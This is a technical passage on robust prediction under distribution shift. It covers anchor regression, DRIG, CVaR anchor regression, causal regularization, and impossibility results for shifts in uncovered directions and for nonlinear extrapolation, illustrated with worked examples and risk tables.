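DRIG's guarantee has the same form as the anchor theorem. Let S_e be the matrix of mean squares and mean products of the noise in environment e, including any shift. The objective equals the worst-case risk over all test environments whose matrix is, in every direction, no larger than

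S_ref + γ × weighted average of (S_e − S_ref).

Protection grows with γ only in the directions of this matrix's second term, because γ doesn't multiply the ordinary noise in S_ref. Shen and colleagues identify the protected directions with the column space of the whole matrix, but that usually includes every direction, because the noise does. When shifts act only on the inputs, the second term's directions form the covered subspace S, calculated from both means and covariances. Outside S, however large γ is, DRIG protects only against shifts that, together with the test noise, have a mean square no larger than that of the reference noise.

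DRIG's result depends on which point the analyst uses as zero for the variables. In the two-input example, the environments shift X1 by +1 and −1, and both shifts have a mean square of 1. If zero is the midpoint between the environments, every predictor has the same risk in both, so DRIG finds no difference between them and returns the least-squares weight of 1.25 for every γ. If the analyst first subtracts one environment's means from all the data, the mean square of X1 is larger by 4 in the other environment, and DRIG works as intended. The shift strengths in its guarantee are then measured from the environment whose means were subtracted.

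### Rare but large shifts

Anchor regression scales all training shifts by the same factor, and its penalty is an average over environments, so a large shift that occurs in few environments contributes little. Protecting against it requires a large γ, which also adds protection in every other covered direction and reduces accuracy. CVaR anchor regression, which Londschien proposed in October 2026, replaces the average in the penalty with the conditional value at risk (CVaR), which here is the mean of the squared average errors over the worst fraction α of the environments, weighted by size. With α = 1, the method is ordinary anchor regression.

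In Londschien's example, 90% of the data come from environments that shift the first input by ±1 and 10% from environments that shift the second by ±3, so the shifts in both directions have a training mean square of 0.9. Ordinary anchor regression needs γ of at least 10 to cover the rare shifts. At γ = 10, it protects a disc of radius 3, which includes shifts in the first input three times as large as any that occurred in that input. With α = 0.1 and γ = 1, CVaR anchor regression protects a diamond whose corners are the training shifts, reaching 3 along the second input but only 1 along the first.

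We can easily calculate the effect on accuracy in the two-input example if we add these rare environments, which make X2 a covered direction, and give η2 the same covariance of 0.5 with ξ as η1.

| Method | Weight on X1 | Weight on X2 | Risk in common environments | Risk in rare environments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least squares | 1.26 | 1.26 | 0.68 | 1.24 |
| Anchor regression, γ = 10 | 1.05 | 1.05 | 0.91 | 0.93 |
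| CVaR anchor regression, α = 0.1, γ = 1 | 1.32 | 1.11 | 0.79 | 0.79 |

CVaR anchor regression does better than anchor regression with γ = 10 in both groups. It removes the confounding from the weight on X2, where shifts are large, but keeps more of it in the weight on X1, where shifts are small and the confounding helps prediction. Ordinary anchor regression has a risk of at least 0.91 in the rare environments for every γ.

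The new guarantee still protects only against shifts in S. Londschien proves that the protected set for given α and γ lies inside that of ordinary anchor regression with penalty γ/α, which contains only covered directions. When α is no larger than the share of the smallest environment, the protected set is exactly the convex hull of the training shifts and their negatives, scaled by √γ. The method changes how far the protection extends in each covered direction, and a rare training environment now counts in full.

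The guarantee also doesn't bound the risk in each training environment, because it assumes that the test environment has the average noise of the training data. An environment with unusually large noise can have a higher risk than the bound even if its shift lies within the set. Londschien chose this so that the method doesn't concentrate on the noisiest environments.

The drawback is a larger sampling error, because the penalty depends on fewer environments. If the shifts are normally distributed, CVaR anchor regression is equivalent to ordinary anchor regression with a larger γ and a higher variance, so it has no advantage. In Londschien's three simulated examples, where the shifts are not normal or the model is misspecified, smaller values of α gave lower test risks once the sample reached about 1,000 observations. He also predicted New York taxi fares, training on 6 million trips from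 July 2019 with the 261 pickup zones as environments and testing on April 2020, during the pandemic. Lowering α and γ together reduced the average error in the worst tenth of zones while keeping the overall average error similar. This result is encouraging, but it doesn't check the theorem, because the test doesn't separate the covered part of the pandemic's effect from the uncovered part.

### Two environments without a causal model

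All the guarantees so far assume linear structural equations that stay the same in the new environment. Berarducci, Lembo and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Regularization for Robust Prediction*, drop that assumption for the training data and require only that the variables have finite variances. Their method takes two environments. For each, it computes a matrix of the mean squares and mean products of all the inputs and the outcome. The worst-case risk of a linear predictor with weights b is then

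average risk in the two environments + (γ/2) (b − b*)ᵀ G⁺ (b − b*).

G⁺ is the difference between the two environments' input matrices, with any negative eigenvalues made positive. The weights b* are those that account for the difference between the two environments in the products of inputs and outcome. In this formula, γ = 0 gives pooled least squares. Because the signs of the eigenvalues no longer matter, neither environment has to be an unshifted reference, and one can vary more in X1 while the other varies more in X2.

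Berarducci and colleagues simulate such a case, in which X1 shifts randomly in one environment and X2 in the other. As γ grows, their method's weights approach the causal coefficients, but those of anchor regression do not, because two environments give only one difference in average errors, which is not enough to determine two unknown coefficients.

The assumption they drop for the training data reappears in the set of test environments. The set contains every distribution whose matrix, which includes the outcome, is at most the average training matrix plus γ/2 times the adjusted difference between the two environments, in all directions. In the two-input example, with the variables measured from the means of one environment, the environments differ by an equal rise in X1 and Y. A new environment in which both rise by 10 belongs to the set if γ is large enough, but one in which X1 rises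 by 10 and Y by 15 is outside it for every γ. In a linear structural model, only the first case is possible. Without such a model, an analyst who sees only the new inputs can't tell which case applies, or therefore whether the guarantee holds.

This guarantee also covers only directions in S. Berarducci and colleagues prove that making the eigenvalues positive doesn't change the directions in which the difference between the input matrices is zero. Raising γ therefore adds no protection in a direction where the two environments had equal mean squares and products. The method can even miss part of S, because it compares raw mean squares and so depends on the origin in the same way as DRIG. With the example's environments at +1 and −1, measured from the midpoint, it finds no difference.

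Their test on gene-expression data gives an idea of how often real shifts fall inside such a set. They predicted the activity of one gene from nine others, training on 11,485 untreated cells and 1,120 cells with an intervention on one of four predictor genes. They then tested on 417 other interventions. By their approximate classification, 121 of these fell within the range of the pooled training data, another 77 fell within the extension from their chosen γ of 1.93, and the remaining 219, more than half, fell outside the guarantee.

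With the full training data, ordinary least squares had lower error than causal regularization in 75.3% of the test environments, mostly by small margins. With only 100 cells from each training environment, ordinary least squares had lower error in 22.8%, and the largest gains from causal regularization came in environments with extreme errors. Some of those environments lay outside the protected set, so the theorem doesn't explain the gains there or give any reason to expect them elsewhere.

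A method by Yang and colleagues protects against some changes in X2 that the training environments never showed. It considers distributions that reweight the training cases according to their predicted outcomes, for example a hospital that admits more of the patients for whom the model predicts a high value. Such a hospital may well have a higher average X2. The relation between inputs and outcome stays the same because only the proportions of patients change. Yang and colleagues combine their penalty with DRIG to protect against both this reweighting and the shifts DRIG covers, and on the same gene-expression data the combination had the lowest worst-case error in most settings. Neither part covers an outside influence that raises X2 by 10 in every patient, because no reweighting of the training cases reproduces it and the training environments do not differ in that direction.

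## Why nothing can be guaranteed in an uncovered direction

In the two-input example, neither training environment shifted X2. If a new environment raises X2 by 10 in every patient, the outcome might rise by 10 or fall by 10, and the training data fit both possibilities equally well, so no predictor can be guaranteed to be robust to this shift.

### Two models with the same training data

Call the equation used so far model A:

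Y = X1 + X2 + ξ

Model B has the same inputs and the same noise terms but a different equation for the outcome:

Y = X1 − X2 + ξ + 2η2

In model B, an intervention that raises X2 by one lowers the outcome by one. The outcome noise is now ξ + 2η2, whose covariance with η2 is 2, so hidden confounding affects the second input as well as the first.

Nothing shifts X2 in training, so X2 equals η2 there. Model B's outcome is then X1 − η2 + ξ + 2η2, which simplifies to X1 + η2 + ξ, the same as model A's. The two models are observationally equivalent in training because they give the same inputs and the same outcome for every patient.

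As a medical example, suppose X2 is the dose of a drug and Y is a score that is higher for sicker patients. In model A, the drug is harmful and each unit raises the score by 1. In model B, each unit lowers the score by 1, but clinicians give one more unit to patients who would score 2 points higher without the drug. In both models, patients with the same X1 who receive one more unit score 1 point higher on average.

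### A lower bound on the error of every predictor

Suppose a new environment shifts X2 by t and leaves X1 unchanged, so that X2 = η2 + t. If m = X1 + η2 + ξ, the outcome is m + t in model A and m − t in model B. The inputs are still identical in the two models, but the outcomes differ by 2t.

Let f be the prediction for some patient. It is the same number in both models, because the inputs are the same. The average of its two squared errors is

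½(m + t − f)² + ½(m − t − f)² = (m − f)² + t².

The first term on the right can't be negative, so the average is at least t² for every patient, and the expected squared errors also average at least t². At least one of them must therefore be t² or more, so every predictor has a risk of at least t² in model A or model B. For a shift of 10, this lower bound is 100, whereas pooled least squares has a risk of 0.81 when neither input shifts.

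The table gives the risks of four predictors after X2 has moved by 10.

| Predictor | Risk in model A | Risk in model B |
|---|---|---|
| 1.25 X1 + X2 (pooled least squares) | 0.81 | 400.81 |
| 1.25 X1 − X2 | 404.81 | 4.81 |
| 1.25 X1 | 101.81 | 101.81 |
| 1.25 X1 + X2 − 10 | 100.81 | 100.81 |

The last predictor subtracts the size of the shift, as if the shift had no effect on the outcome. Raising its weight on X1 to 1.5 would lower both risks to 100.75. With normally distributed noise, no predictor has a lower maximum risk over the two models.

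Both kinds of guarantee fail here. The error can be 100 or more, and most of it is excess over the best predictor. Someone who knew that model A was true could use the first predictor in the table, with a risk of 0.81 however far X2 moved, and someone who knew that model B was true could use the second, with a risk of 4.81. Any predictor chosen without knowing which model is true therefore has an excess of at least 95 in one of them.

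### What the bound covers

The algebra holds for any number f, whether it comes from a linear formula, a neural network or a committee of doctors. The training method doesn't matter either, since it would receive the same data in both models and return the same predictor. In the example, anchor regression gives X2 a weight of 1 for every γ, so its risk in model B includes the same 400 as the least-squares risk.

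Collecting more patients from the training environments would not help, and neither would testing the predictor on held-out patients. *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026) makes this point for causal models with binary variables. Some combinations of values are missing from a sample by chance, and held-out data may contain them. Others are permanently missing. Models that fill in those combinations differently behave identically on observations, so no held-out evaluation can detect the remaining risk.

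An analyst might also randomise, for example by tossing a coin to choose between the first two predictors in the table. The inequality holds for each outcome of the toss, so it holds on average. Choosing this way gives an expected risk of about 203 in both models.

The bound still applies even if the analyst sees all the inputs from the new environment before making any predictions. These inputs show that the mean of X2 has risen by 10. Kostin and colleagues point out that such data let the analyst calculate a limit on the shift instead of guessing one. But the inputs are the same in models A and B, so they don't show how the shift affects the outcome. With normal noise, the best prediction in the new environment would be 1.5 X1 + X2 in model A and 1.5 X1 + X2 − 20 in model B. Only outcomes from the new environment could show which prediction is right.

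The same obstacle exists for classifiers. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) proves that an analyst who knows the entire training distribution and the entire distribution of test inputs still cannot determine an arbitrary classifier's accuracy on the test data unless further assumptions fix the relation between inputs and labels there. Estimating a classifier's accuracy is therefore as hard, in general, as finding the best classifier.

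Similar inputs and a stable relation between inputs and labels don't guarantee robustness either. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) describes a theorem in which both conditions hold, yet a method that learns from labelled training data and unlabelled test inputs can, with high probability, be wrong more than half the time. The theorem doesn't assume that some single model has low error in both environments, which the survey reports as a third necessary condition. An analyst can't check that condition without test labels.

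### Why no larger bound would be safe

Model B's coefficient of −1 was only one choice. For any number k, the model

Y = X1 + k X2 + ξ + (1 − k) η2

gives the same training data. Model A is the case k = 1 and model B the case k = −1. After a shift of t, the outcome is m + kt, so it differs from model A's outcome by (1 − k)t. The same algebra then shows that every predictor has a risk of at least ((1 − k)t/2)² in one of the two models.

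With k = −99 and a shift of 10, the risk is 250,000. Even a shift of 0.1 gives a risk of 100 when k = −199. For any finite bound, the training data allow some value of k that makes the risk exceed it. Kostin and colleagues also conclude that the worst-case risk in their general model can be infinite without further assumptions. Limiting the size of the coefficients would make the worst-case risk finite, with a value that depends on the limit.

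### The general statement

Kostin and colleagues extend this construction to any number of inputs. Suppose that one training environment has no shift, and let α be any vector at right angles to S, of any length. Replace the causal coefficients β by β + α, and replace the outcome noise ξ by ξ − α·η. Since X = A + η, the outcome becomes

Y = (β + α)·X + ξ − α·η = β·X + ξ + α·A.

Every training shift A lies in S, so α·A is zero and the outcome in training doesn't change. Model B is the case α = (0, −2).

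Comparing environments fixes the part of β in S, so these are the only changes to β that the training data allow. This is the first half of Kostin and colleagues' Proposition 1. The training data determine the causal coefficients up to an arbitrary vector in the uncovered subspace, and each choice of that vector has matching hidden confounding. If C is the covariance matrix of η and c is the vector of covariances between η and ξ, then c changes to c − Cα, and the variance of the outcome noise changes by αᵀCα − 2α·c. In the example, the covariance of η2 with the outcome noise rises from 0 to 2, and the variance of the outcome noise from 1 to 5.

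In a new environment with shift v, the outcomes in the two models differ by α·v. If v lies within S, the difference is zero, so all the equivalent models agree on the outcome. If v has any uncovered part, however small, we can make the difference as large as we like by choosing a long enough α in the direction of that part.

The four hospitals with three inputs, whose uncovered direction was (1, 1, 0), illustrate this for a shift that is only partly uncovered. Suppose all three causal coefficients are 1. Adding α = (−2, −2, 0) changes them to −1, −1 and 1, which fits the four hospitals equally well because β1 − β2 and β3 stay the same. If a fifth hospital raises X1 by 4 and X3 by 3, the mean outcome rises by 7 with the first set of coefficients and falls by 1 with the second. The two means differ by 8, so every predictor has a risk of at least 16 in one of the models.

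The second half of Proposition 1 concerns the best linear predictor for a given set of shifts. Let M be the matrix that limits the mean square of the shifts in every direction. The weights with the lowest worst-case risk are

β + (M + C)⁻¹ c.

In the equivalent model with β + α and c − Cα, the same formula gives weights that differ from these by (M + C)⁻¹Mα. If all possible shifts lie in S, Mα = 0 and the weights are identical, so the best predictor is identified even when the causal coefficients aren't.

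In the two-input example, if only X1 can shift, with strength up to 99, the best weights are 1.005 on X1 and 1 on X2 in both models A and B, even though the causal coefficient of X2 in model B is −1. If X2 can also shift, with strength up to 100, the best weight on X2 is still 1 in model A but changes to −0.98 in model B.

This ambiguity doesn't depend on reading the equations causally. Berarducci and colleagues assume no causal model for the training data, but the weights b* that account for the difference between their two environments are unique only if the environments differ in every direction. They expect multiple solutions to arise naturally when interventions affect only some of the inputs. In the example, with the variables measured from the means of one environment, (1, 1) and (1, −1) are both solutions. Berarducci and colleagues prove that their penalty is the same for every solution,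 so the ambiguity doesn't affect the guarantee for covered shifts.

### When the new environment changes the confounding

Coverage alone isn't enough if the shift isn't simply added to the inputs. Proposition 4.2 of Christiansen and colleagues shows this for a single input whose causal coefficient can be identified from the training data. The guarantee fails because the new environment changes how a hidden variable affects the input.

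Their models contain a hidden variable H and an observed outside influence, here called Z:

H = σ ε_H

X = γZ + ε_X + H/σ

Y = βX + ε_Y + H/σ

The ε terms are independent noise, each with variance 1, and σ sets the scale of H. In training, H affects X and Y only through H/σ, which equals ε_H for every σ, so the training data contain no information about σ. The data do identify β if γ isn't zero, because Z is then an instrumental variable.

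The new environment replaces the equation for X with X = iH, where i is a positive number. A hospital would do something like this if a protocol set the dose in proportion to a sign of severity that clinicians see at the bedside but don't record. The scale of H now matters, since

Y = (β + 1/(iσ)) X + ε_Y.

With β = 1 and i = 1, the best weight on X is 2 if σ = 1 and 1.01 if σ = 100.

A predictor with weight b has a risk of ((β − b)iσ + 1)² + 1. For the causal weight, b = β, this is 2 for every σ. For any other weight, it grows without limit as σ increases. A weight of 1.1, only slightly too high, has a risk of 82 if σ = 100 and 9,802 if σ = 1,000. The causal weight still isn't the best choice in any of these models, because someone who knew σ could reach a risk of 1. The causal predictor therefore has an excess of 1, and every other predictor can have an arbitrarily large excess, so no predictor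 meets Christiansen and colleagues' definition of distribution generalization.

A hospital would be better off here than with an unknown shift of X2, because the causal predictor still has a known error. If a risk of 2 is acceptable, the hospital can use the predictor safely, but it has no guarantee that the predictor is close to the best one.

The additive model excludes this kind of change by requiring the shift to be independent of the noise. Christiansen and colleagues use a broader condition, which requires the hidden variables to enter the inputs only through the same term as in training. They call interventions that meet this condition *confounding-preserving*, and additive shifts are one example. Under this condition, their positive results require the causal function to be identified. For inputs beyond the training range, they also require a rule for extending that function, which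 matters when relations are nonlinear.

It is therefore not enough to assume that the causes of the outcome work the same way everywhere. *Adapting, Fast and Slow* (2025) gives another very simple case with hidden confounding, in which the old and new environments share the function that produces Y from X and the unobserved variables. The relation between X and Y in the new environment still can't be calculated from the old one. But we can calculate a set of relations that must contain the true one, and choose the predictor with the lowest worst-case risk over that set.

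### What the impossibility result does not imply

The proof shows that for every predictor there is a model in which it does badly. It doesn't show that any single model makes every predictor do badly, and neither of the two models in the example does. If model A is true, pooled least squares works as well after a shift of 10 in X2 as it did before. A hospital that used it would have a good predictor, but no proof of that in advance.

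Good results after new shifts are therefore compatible with the theorem, which concerns what holds for all shifts. For example, in the same paper as their impossibility result, Garg and colleagues present a method that estimates a classifier's accuracy from unlabelled test inputs. The method chooses a confidence threshold so that, on held-out data from the training distribution, the share of cases below the threshold equals the error rate. The share of test inputs below the same threshold is then the estimated error. On several image and text benchmarks, the estimates were two to four times as accurate as those of earlier methods. Garg and colleagues nevertheless state that the method must fail for some kinds of shift, and the benchmark results are evidence only about shifts similar to those tested.

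The result also gives no reason to think that the chosen predictor fails in the true model. Pooled least squares does badly if model B is true, but the weights 1.25 and −1 would do badly if model A is true. The training data cannot help anyone decide which model is true, because both models make the observed data equally probable. Someone who gave model B a probability of 1% before seeing the data should still give it 1% afterwards. For that person, pooled least squares has an expected risk of 4.81 after a shift of 10, which may be acceptable. But the 1% came from outside the training data, and the risk is still about 401 if model B is true.

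Ignoring X2 is also unsafe. The third predictor in the table abstains in the uncovered direction by giving X2 a weight of zero, so its predictions don't react to the shift. But the outcome rises by 10 in model A and falls by 10 in model B, and the predictor misses both changes. If X2 shifted by 100, the predictor's risk would be about 10,002. Abstaining works well only if the shift has little effect on the outcome. With k = 0 there is no effect, and the risk is 1.81 however far X2 moves. Abstaining does prevent the predictor's own reaction from adding to the error caused by the outcome's movement, as happens with pooled least squares in model B, where the risk reaches 400.81.

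### Whether model B is contrived

Model B may look contrived to defeat the analyst. It requires a causal coefficient of −1 and exactly enough confounding to make the coefficient appear to be +1, and one could reasonably dismiss that as a coincidence.

But every possible causal coefficient implies a specific amount of confounding. The analyst observes a coefficient of 1 on X2, which is the sum of the causal coefficient and a contribution from hidden confounding. If the causal coefficient is −1, the contribution must be 2, and if the causal coefficient is 1, the contribution must be exactly 0. Models A and B therefore both require a specific contribution. Whether 0 is more plausible than 2 depends on how X2 gets its values. For a drug such as a vasopressor, which clinicians give to severely ill patients, a contribution of exactly 0 would be surprising.

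Weaker confounding than in model B does less damage, but it can still invalidate a guarantee. This addresses a better version of the objection, which is that the confounding in model B is implausibly strong because η2 has a correlation of 0.89 with the outcome noise. The table shows the risk of pooled least squares after a shift of 10 in X2 for several values of k.

| Causal coefficient k | Correlation of η2 with the outcome noise | Risk after a shift of 10 |
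|---|---|---|
| 1 (model A) | 0 | 0.81 |
| 0.9 | 0.10 | 1.81 |
| 0.5 | 0.45 | 25.81 |
| 0 | 0.71 | 100.81 |
| −1 (model B) | 0.89 | 400.81 |

A correlation of 0.1 is plausible, and it more than doubles the risk because a strong shift magnifies even a small error in the coefficient.

Garg and colleagues give an example with two standard assumptions about the shift. Suppose a classifier sees one measurement, which is normally distributed with variance 1 around −1 for healthy patients and around +1 for sick patients. (The numbers here are added for illustration.) Half the training patients are sick. At a new hospital, the measurements look like a mixture of 10% from the healthy training distribution and 90% from the sick one. Under *label shift*, the disease has become more frequent but affects the measurement as before, so 90% of the new patients are sick. Under *covariate shift*, patients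 with a given measurement are as likely to be sick as before, so only about 72% are sick. Classifying every patient as sick therefore gives an error of 10% under the first assumption and about 28% under the second. We can't tell from the training data and the new measurements which assumption is right.

Unobserved variables also matter in practice. *Omitted Variable Bias in Language Models Under Distribution Shift* (2026) reports experiments in which ignoring them led to overly optimistic estimates of a model's performance on new data. Reddy and colleagues also found evidence of widespread hidden confounding in tabular benchmarks. Neither finding shows how strong the confounding is in any particular hospital, so an analyst may still have good reasons to rule out model B.

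A guarantee has to include those reasons as an explicit assumption. For example, assuming that X2 has no hidden confounding excludes every value of k except 1. Pooled least squares then has a guaranteed risk of 0.81 for every shift of X2, as long as X1 doesn't shift. Doctors who know how the hospital chooses its doses can judge whether that assumption is realistic, which they couldn't do if the analyst had left model B out of the calculation without saying why.

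## Why extending strength also needs an assumption when relations are nonlinear

The guarantees for strong shifts in covered directions depend on a linear outcome equation, in which a shift ten times as large has ten times the effect. If the relation may be nonlinear, we can infer little about the effect of a large shift from the effect of a small one in the same direction.

The two-input example shows this if the noise η1 is uniform between −1.73 and 1.73, which keeps its variance at 1. The environments shift X1 by ±1, so it lies between −2.73 and 2.73 in training. In model A, X1 contributes its own value to the outcome. In a second model, it contributes X1 up to a value of 3 and 6 − X1 above that, like a drug whose effect reverses at high doses. No training patient has X1 above 2.73, so both models fit the data equally well. After a shift of 10 in X1, their outcomes differ by 14 on average.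 By the averaging argument used for X2, every predictor then has a risk of at least 50 in one of the two models. If we could assume linearity, the causal weights would guarantee a risk of 1.

When relations are nonlinear, the *support* of the training inputs matters, meaning the set of values they can take. An intervention is *support-extending* if it produces inputs outside that set. With several inputs, the support consists of combinations of values. If the training hospitals treated young patients and patients with kidney failure, but no young patients with kidney failure, then a young patient with kidney failure is outside the support.

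If η1 is normally distributed, the support of X1 is the whole real line, so unlimited data would in principle reveal the outcome at X1 = 10. But even in the environment that raises X1, only about one patient in 10¹⁹ would have a value that high. Christiansen and colleagues point out that any finite sample lies in a bounded region, so predictions outside that region need a restriction on the function even when the support is unlimited.

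### Inside the training range

In the model of Christiansen and colleagues, the outcome is f(X) plus noise, and the inputs X are g(Z) plus noise. The causal function f can have any shape. Z is again an observed outside influence, and g describes its effect on the inputs. A hidden variable can affect both noise terms.

Their Proposition 4.3 gives a guarantee if the training data identify f on the support and the new inputs stay within it. It also requires that either all the new environments preserve the confounding, as additive shifts do, or at least one removes it, for example by setting a drug's dose at random.

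If the environments preserve the confounding, the analyst can subtract f(X) from Y to get the outcome noise, and subtract the average inputs for each value of Z from X to get the input noise. The analyst then knows how the two noises vary together and can calculate what data any new shift would produce. If at least one environment removes the confounding, f has the lowest worst-case risk of any predictor. Its error is the outcome noise in every environment, and where there is no confounding, any departure from f adds to that error.

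Two environments may not be enough to identify a curve, which requires more than identifying a slope. Suppose the contribution of X1 is X1 + 2 sin(πX1) and the outcome noise is ξ + 2 sin(πη1). In training, X1 equals η1 + 1 or η1 − 1, and in both cases sin(πX1) = −sin(πη1). The sine terms cancel, so every patient has the same outcome as in model A. In a new environment with no shift, X1 = η1 and the sine terms add to 4 sin(πη1). All the inputs lie within the training range, yet every predictor has a risk of at least 2.2 in one of the two models, and larger sine terms would raise this bound without limit. An outside influence that varies continuously would rule out this model, because the terms cancel only for particular shifts.

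Staying within the training range doesn't make up for a lack of coverage either. A small shift in X2 produces mostly values within that range, but X2's causal coefficient could still be 1 or −1.

### Beyond the training range

For support-extending interventions, Proposition 4.4 also requires that any two functions the analyst considers possible agree everywhere if they agree on the support. Linear functions meet this condition if the inputs vary in every direction. Polynomials of a fixed degree in one input also meet it, as do differentiable functions that continue in a straight line from the edge of the support. Under this condition, the guarantee covers shifts of any strength.

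However, several of these classes can fit the same data and give different predictions. Suppose the data show that f(x) = x² between −2.73 and 2.73. At x = 10, f is 100 if it is quadratic everywhere but about 47 if it continues in a straight line from the edge of that range, and no observation inside the range can show which is right.

Fitted models differ in the same way. *Improving predictions by nonlinear regression models from outlying input data* (2020) fits nonlinear models with three different activation functions (the functions that let a neural network's output bend) to 100 noisy training points from a toy problem. The averaged predictions were very similar within the training range but quite different outside it. Beyond the edge of that range, a straight line continuing the model's slope was closer to the truth than the model's own predictions. This is some evidence for linear continuation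 as a default, but it comes from one artificial problem.

Even with the right class of functions, imprecise estimates can cause large errors in extrapolation. An error of 0.01 in the coefficient of x² changes the prediction at x = 10 by 1, and the same error in the coefficient of x³ changes it by 10. The analyst may also have chosen a continuation without noticing. *Extrapolation-Aware Nonparametric Statistical Inference* (Pfister and Bühlmann, 2024) explains that methods such as tree ensembles implicitly assume that the function stays constant outside the support of the training data.

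### Why continuity is not enough

Suppose the analyst assumes only that f is continuous. Proposition 4.7 shows that no guarantee is then possible for support-extending interventions, even if the training data identify f perfectly on the support. (The new inputs must reach a whole region outside the support, not just isolated points.)

For any continuous predictor, the proof constructs a model in which that predictor fails. It uses a region outside the training range that some of the new patients will enter. The new causal function equals f throughout the training range, equals the predictor's output plus a constant in that region, and is continuous in between. The training data stay the same, but the predictor is now wrong by that constant for every patient in the region, apart from noise. If the noise has variance 1 and 10% of new patients enter the region, a constant of about 35 makes the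 excess risk at least 100. Because the constant can be arbitrarily large, the excess risk has no upper limit.

Ben-David, Luu and colleagues had proved a similar result for classifiers about a decade earlier, in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (2010). They consider an algorithm that receives labelled training cases and unlabelled inputs from the new environment. In one of their constructions, the training inputs lie at odd multiples of a small number and the new inputs at even multiples. Two labelling rules agree on every training case, but one labels all the new cases 1 and the other labels them all 0. A classifier's error rates on the new cases under the two rules add up to 1, so it is wrong at least half the time under one of them.

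This construction satisfies the covariate-shift assumption, but the assumption doesn't help because no input occurs in both environments. The theorem in *A survey on domain adaptation theory* about similar inputs and a stable relation is based on this construction. Ben-David and colleagues also prove that covariate shift isn't enough when the input distributions differ, even if some simple classifier is accurate in both environments. Similar input distributions and such a classifier are together sufficient without covariate shift.

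They also show that reweighting the training cases to resemble the new inputs can do as much harm as good. Suppose the training inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, with label 0 between 0.7 and 0.9 and label 1 elsewhere. The classifier predicts 1 below a threshold and 0 above it, and the best threshold on the training data is 0.7. Now suppose all the new inputs lie between 0.9 and 1. The original classifier predicts 0 for all of them, while the reweighted one predicts 1. Reweighting therefore corrects every prediction if the labels are still 1, but makes every prediction wrong if they have changed to 0. The training data and the new inputs are identical in both cases.

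These results hold even without hidden confounding, so removing it would not solve the problem of inputs outside the training range. Finite samples add another difficulty, because they may miss some possible inputs. *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David and Urner) shows that even under very strong assumptions about how the two environments are related, the number of cases needed can grow without limit as the number of possible inputs grows. In some settings, most of those cases can be unlabelled inputs from the new environment, which are often much cheaper to collect than labelled ones.

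### New values of an outside influence

An analyst may anticipate a change in Z instead of a change in the inputs. For example, Z could be the price of a drug, which affects patients only through how much of it clinicians prescribe. If the analyst knows g at the new price, they can calculate the resulting shift in the inputs and apply the earlier conditions (Proposition 4.8). Assuming that g is continuous is enough for a price within the range already seen, but for a price outside that range the analyst also needs a rule for extending g.

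Without such a rule, Proposition 4.9 rules out a guarantee even if f is linear. Suppose the new price shifts X1 in the two-input example by G. For a predictor with weight b on X1 and 1 on X2, the earlier risk formula becomes

(1 − b)²(1 + G²) + (1 − b) + 1.

A weight of 1.05, which worked well for moderate shifts, gives a risk of about 26 when G = 100. A continuous g can match the data at all the observed prices and still take any value G at a price well outside their range, so every weight except the causal one can have an arbitrarily large risk.

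The causal weight still doesn't meet the definition of distribution generalization, because someone who knew G could do slightly better. But the excess in this example is never more than 0.25, so a hospital that knew the causal coefficient could reasonably ignore the difference. The problem is more serious for predictors that use the confounding to improve accuracy, such as anchor regression with a moderate penalty. They need a limit on how far the inputs shift, and the new price alone doesn't set one.

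If Z is a list of hospitals, a new hospital is a new category, and continuity doesn't restrict g there. Christiansen and colleagues note that an unseen category can take the inputs outside the training range, where Proposition 4.7 applies. The analyst therefore has to use knowledge of the new hospital's inputs to limit the shift.

The table lists the conditions. Changes to the inputs must also meet the condition on confounding described above, which changes to Z meet automatically.

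| What changes | New inputs within the training range? | Conditions for a guarantee | When a guarantee is impossible |
|---|---|---|---|
| The inputs | Yes | The data identify f on the range (4.3) | |
| The inputs | No | The data identify f on the range, and its values there fix it everywhere (4.4) | f can be any continuous function (4.7) |
| Z | Yes | The data identify f on the range and g at the new Z (4.8) | |
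| Z | No | The data identify f on the range and g at the new Z, and the values of f on the range fix it everywhere (4.8) | g can be any continuous function beyond the observed Z, even if f is linear (4.9) |

These conditions are sufficient, but not all of them are always necessary. For instance, if Z takes only values that occurred in training, the analyst doesn't need to identify f, because the training data show what happens at each value.

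### Limiting the slope

A useful assumption, weaker than fixing f everywhere but stronger than continuity alone, is that the slope of f never exceeds some number K in magnitude. If two such functions agree at the edge of the training range, each can move away from their common value by at most Kδ over a distance δ, so they differ by at most 2Kδ.

Proposition 4.5 turns this into a limit on the excess risk. Let δ be the largest distance from a new input to the nearest point of the support, and suppose at least one of the possible new environments removes the confounding. Any predictor that equals f on the support and respects the slope limit then has an excess of at most

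4δ²K² + 4δK√Var(ξ).

The first term is the square of 2Kδ. The second accounts for possible correlation between the predictor's error and the outcome noise, and it is zero if all the new environments remove the confounding. For environments that preserve the confounding, as in the additive model, Proposition 4.6 gives the looser bound 12δ²K² + 32δK√Var(ξ). This bound applies to the best predictor for any one of the models that fit the training data.

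With K = 2 and a noise variance of 1, the limits on the excess are as follows.

| Distance δ outside the range | At least one environment removes confounding | All environments remove it | All environments preserve it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.96 | 0.16 | 6.88 |
| 0.5 | 8 | 4 | 44 |
| 1 | 24 | 16 | 112 |
| 9 | 1,368 | 1,296 | 4,464 |

The last row corresponds to a shift of 10 in the two-input example, which raises the largest value of X1 from 2.73 to 11.73. A limit in the thousands is too large to be useful to a hospital, so a bounded slope helps only for inputs close to the training range.

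Christiansen and colleagues leave open how tight their limits are, and with one input we can improve on them. Suppose the new environments set X to fixed values, which removes the confounding. A predictor that stays constant beyond the edge of the range is wrong by at most Kδ instead of 2Kδ, so its excess is at most K²δ², a quarter of the figure in the third column. No predictor can guarantee less, because f could rise or fall with slope K beyond the edge. With K = 2 and a distance of 0.5, the unavoidable excess is 1, equal to the noise variance.

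The analyst still has to justify a value for K. Pfister and Bühlmann take it from the data by assuming that the slope outside the support is never more extreme, in any direction, than the slopes inside it. They derive upper and lower limits for f at every point. The limits coincide within the support and usually move apart outside it, so an analyst can see where a prediction starts to depend on extrapolation. The same approach works with curvature or higher derivatives in place of the slope.

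But the choice of derivative is itself an assumption that the data can't test. For f(x) = x², again on the range from −2.73 to 2.73, slopes run from −5.46 to 5.46. Assuming that slopes stay within those limits outside the range puts f(10) between −32 and 47. The curvature is 2 everywhere in the range, and assuming that it stays 2 outside the range puts f(10) at exactly 100. The two answers don't overlap, although both use perfect knowledge of the function in the training range.

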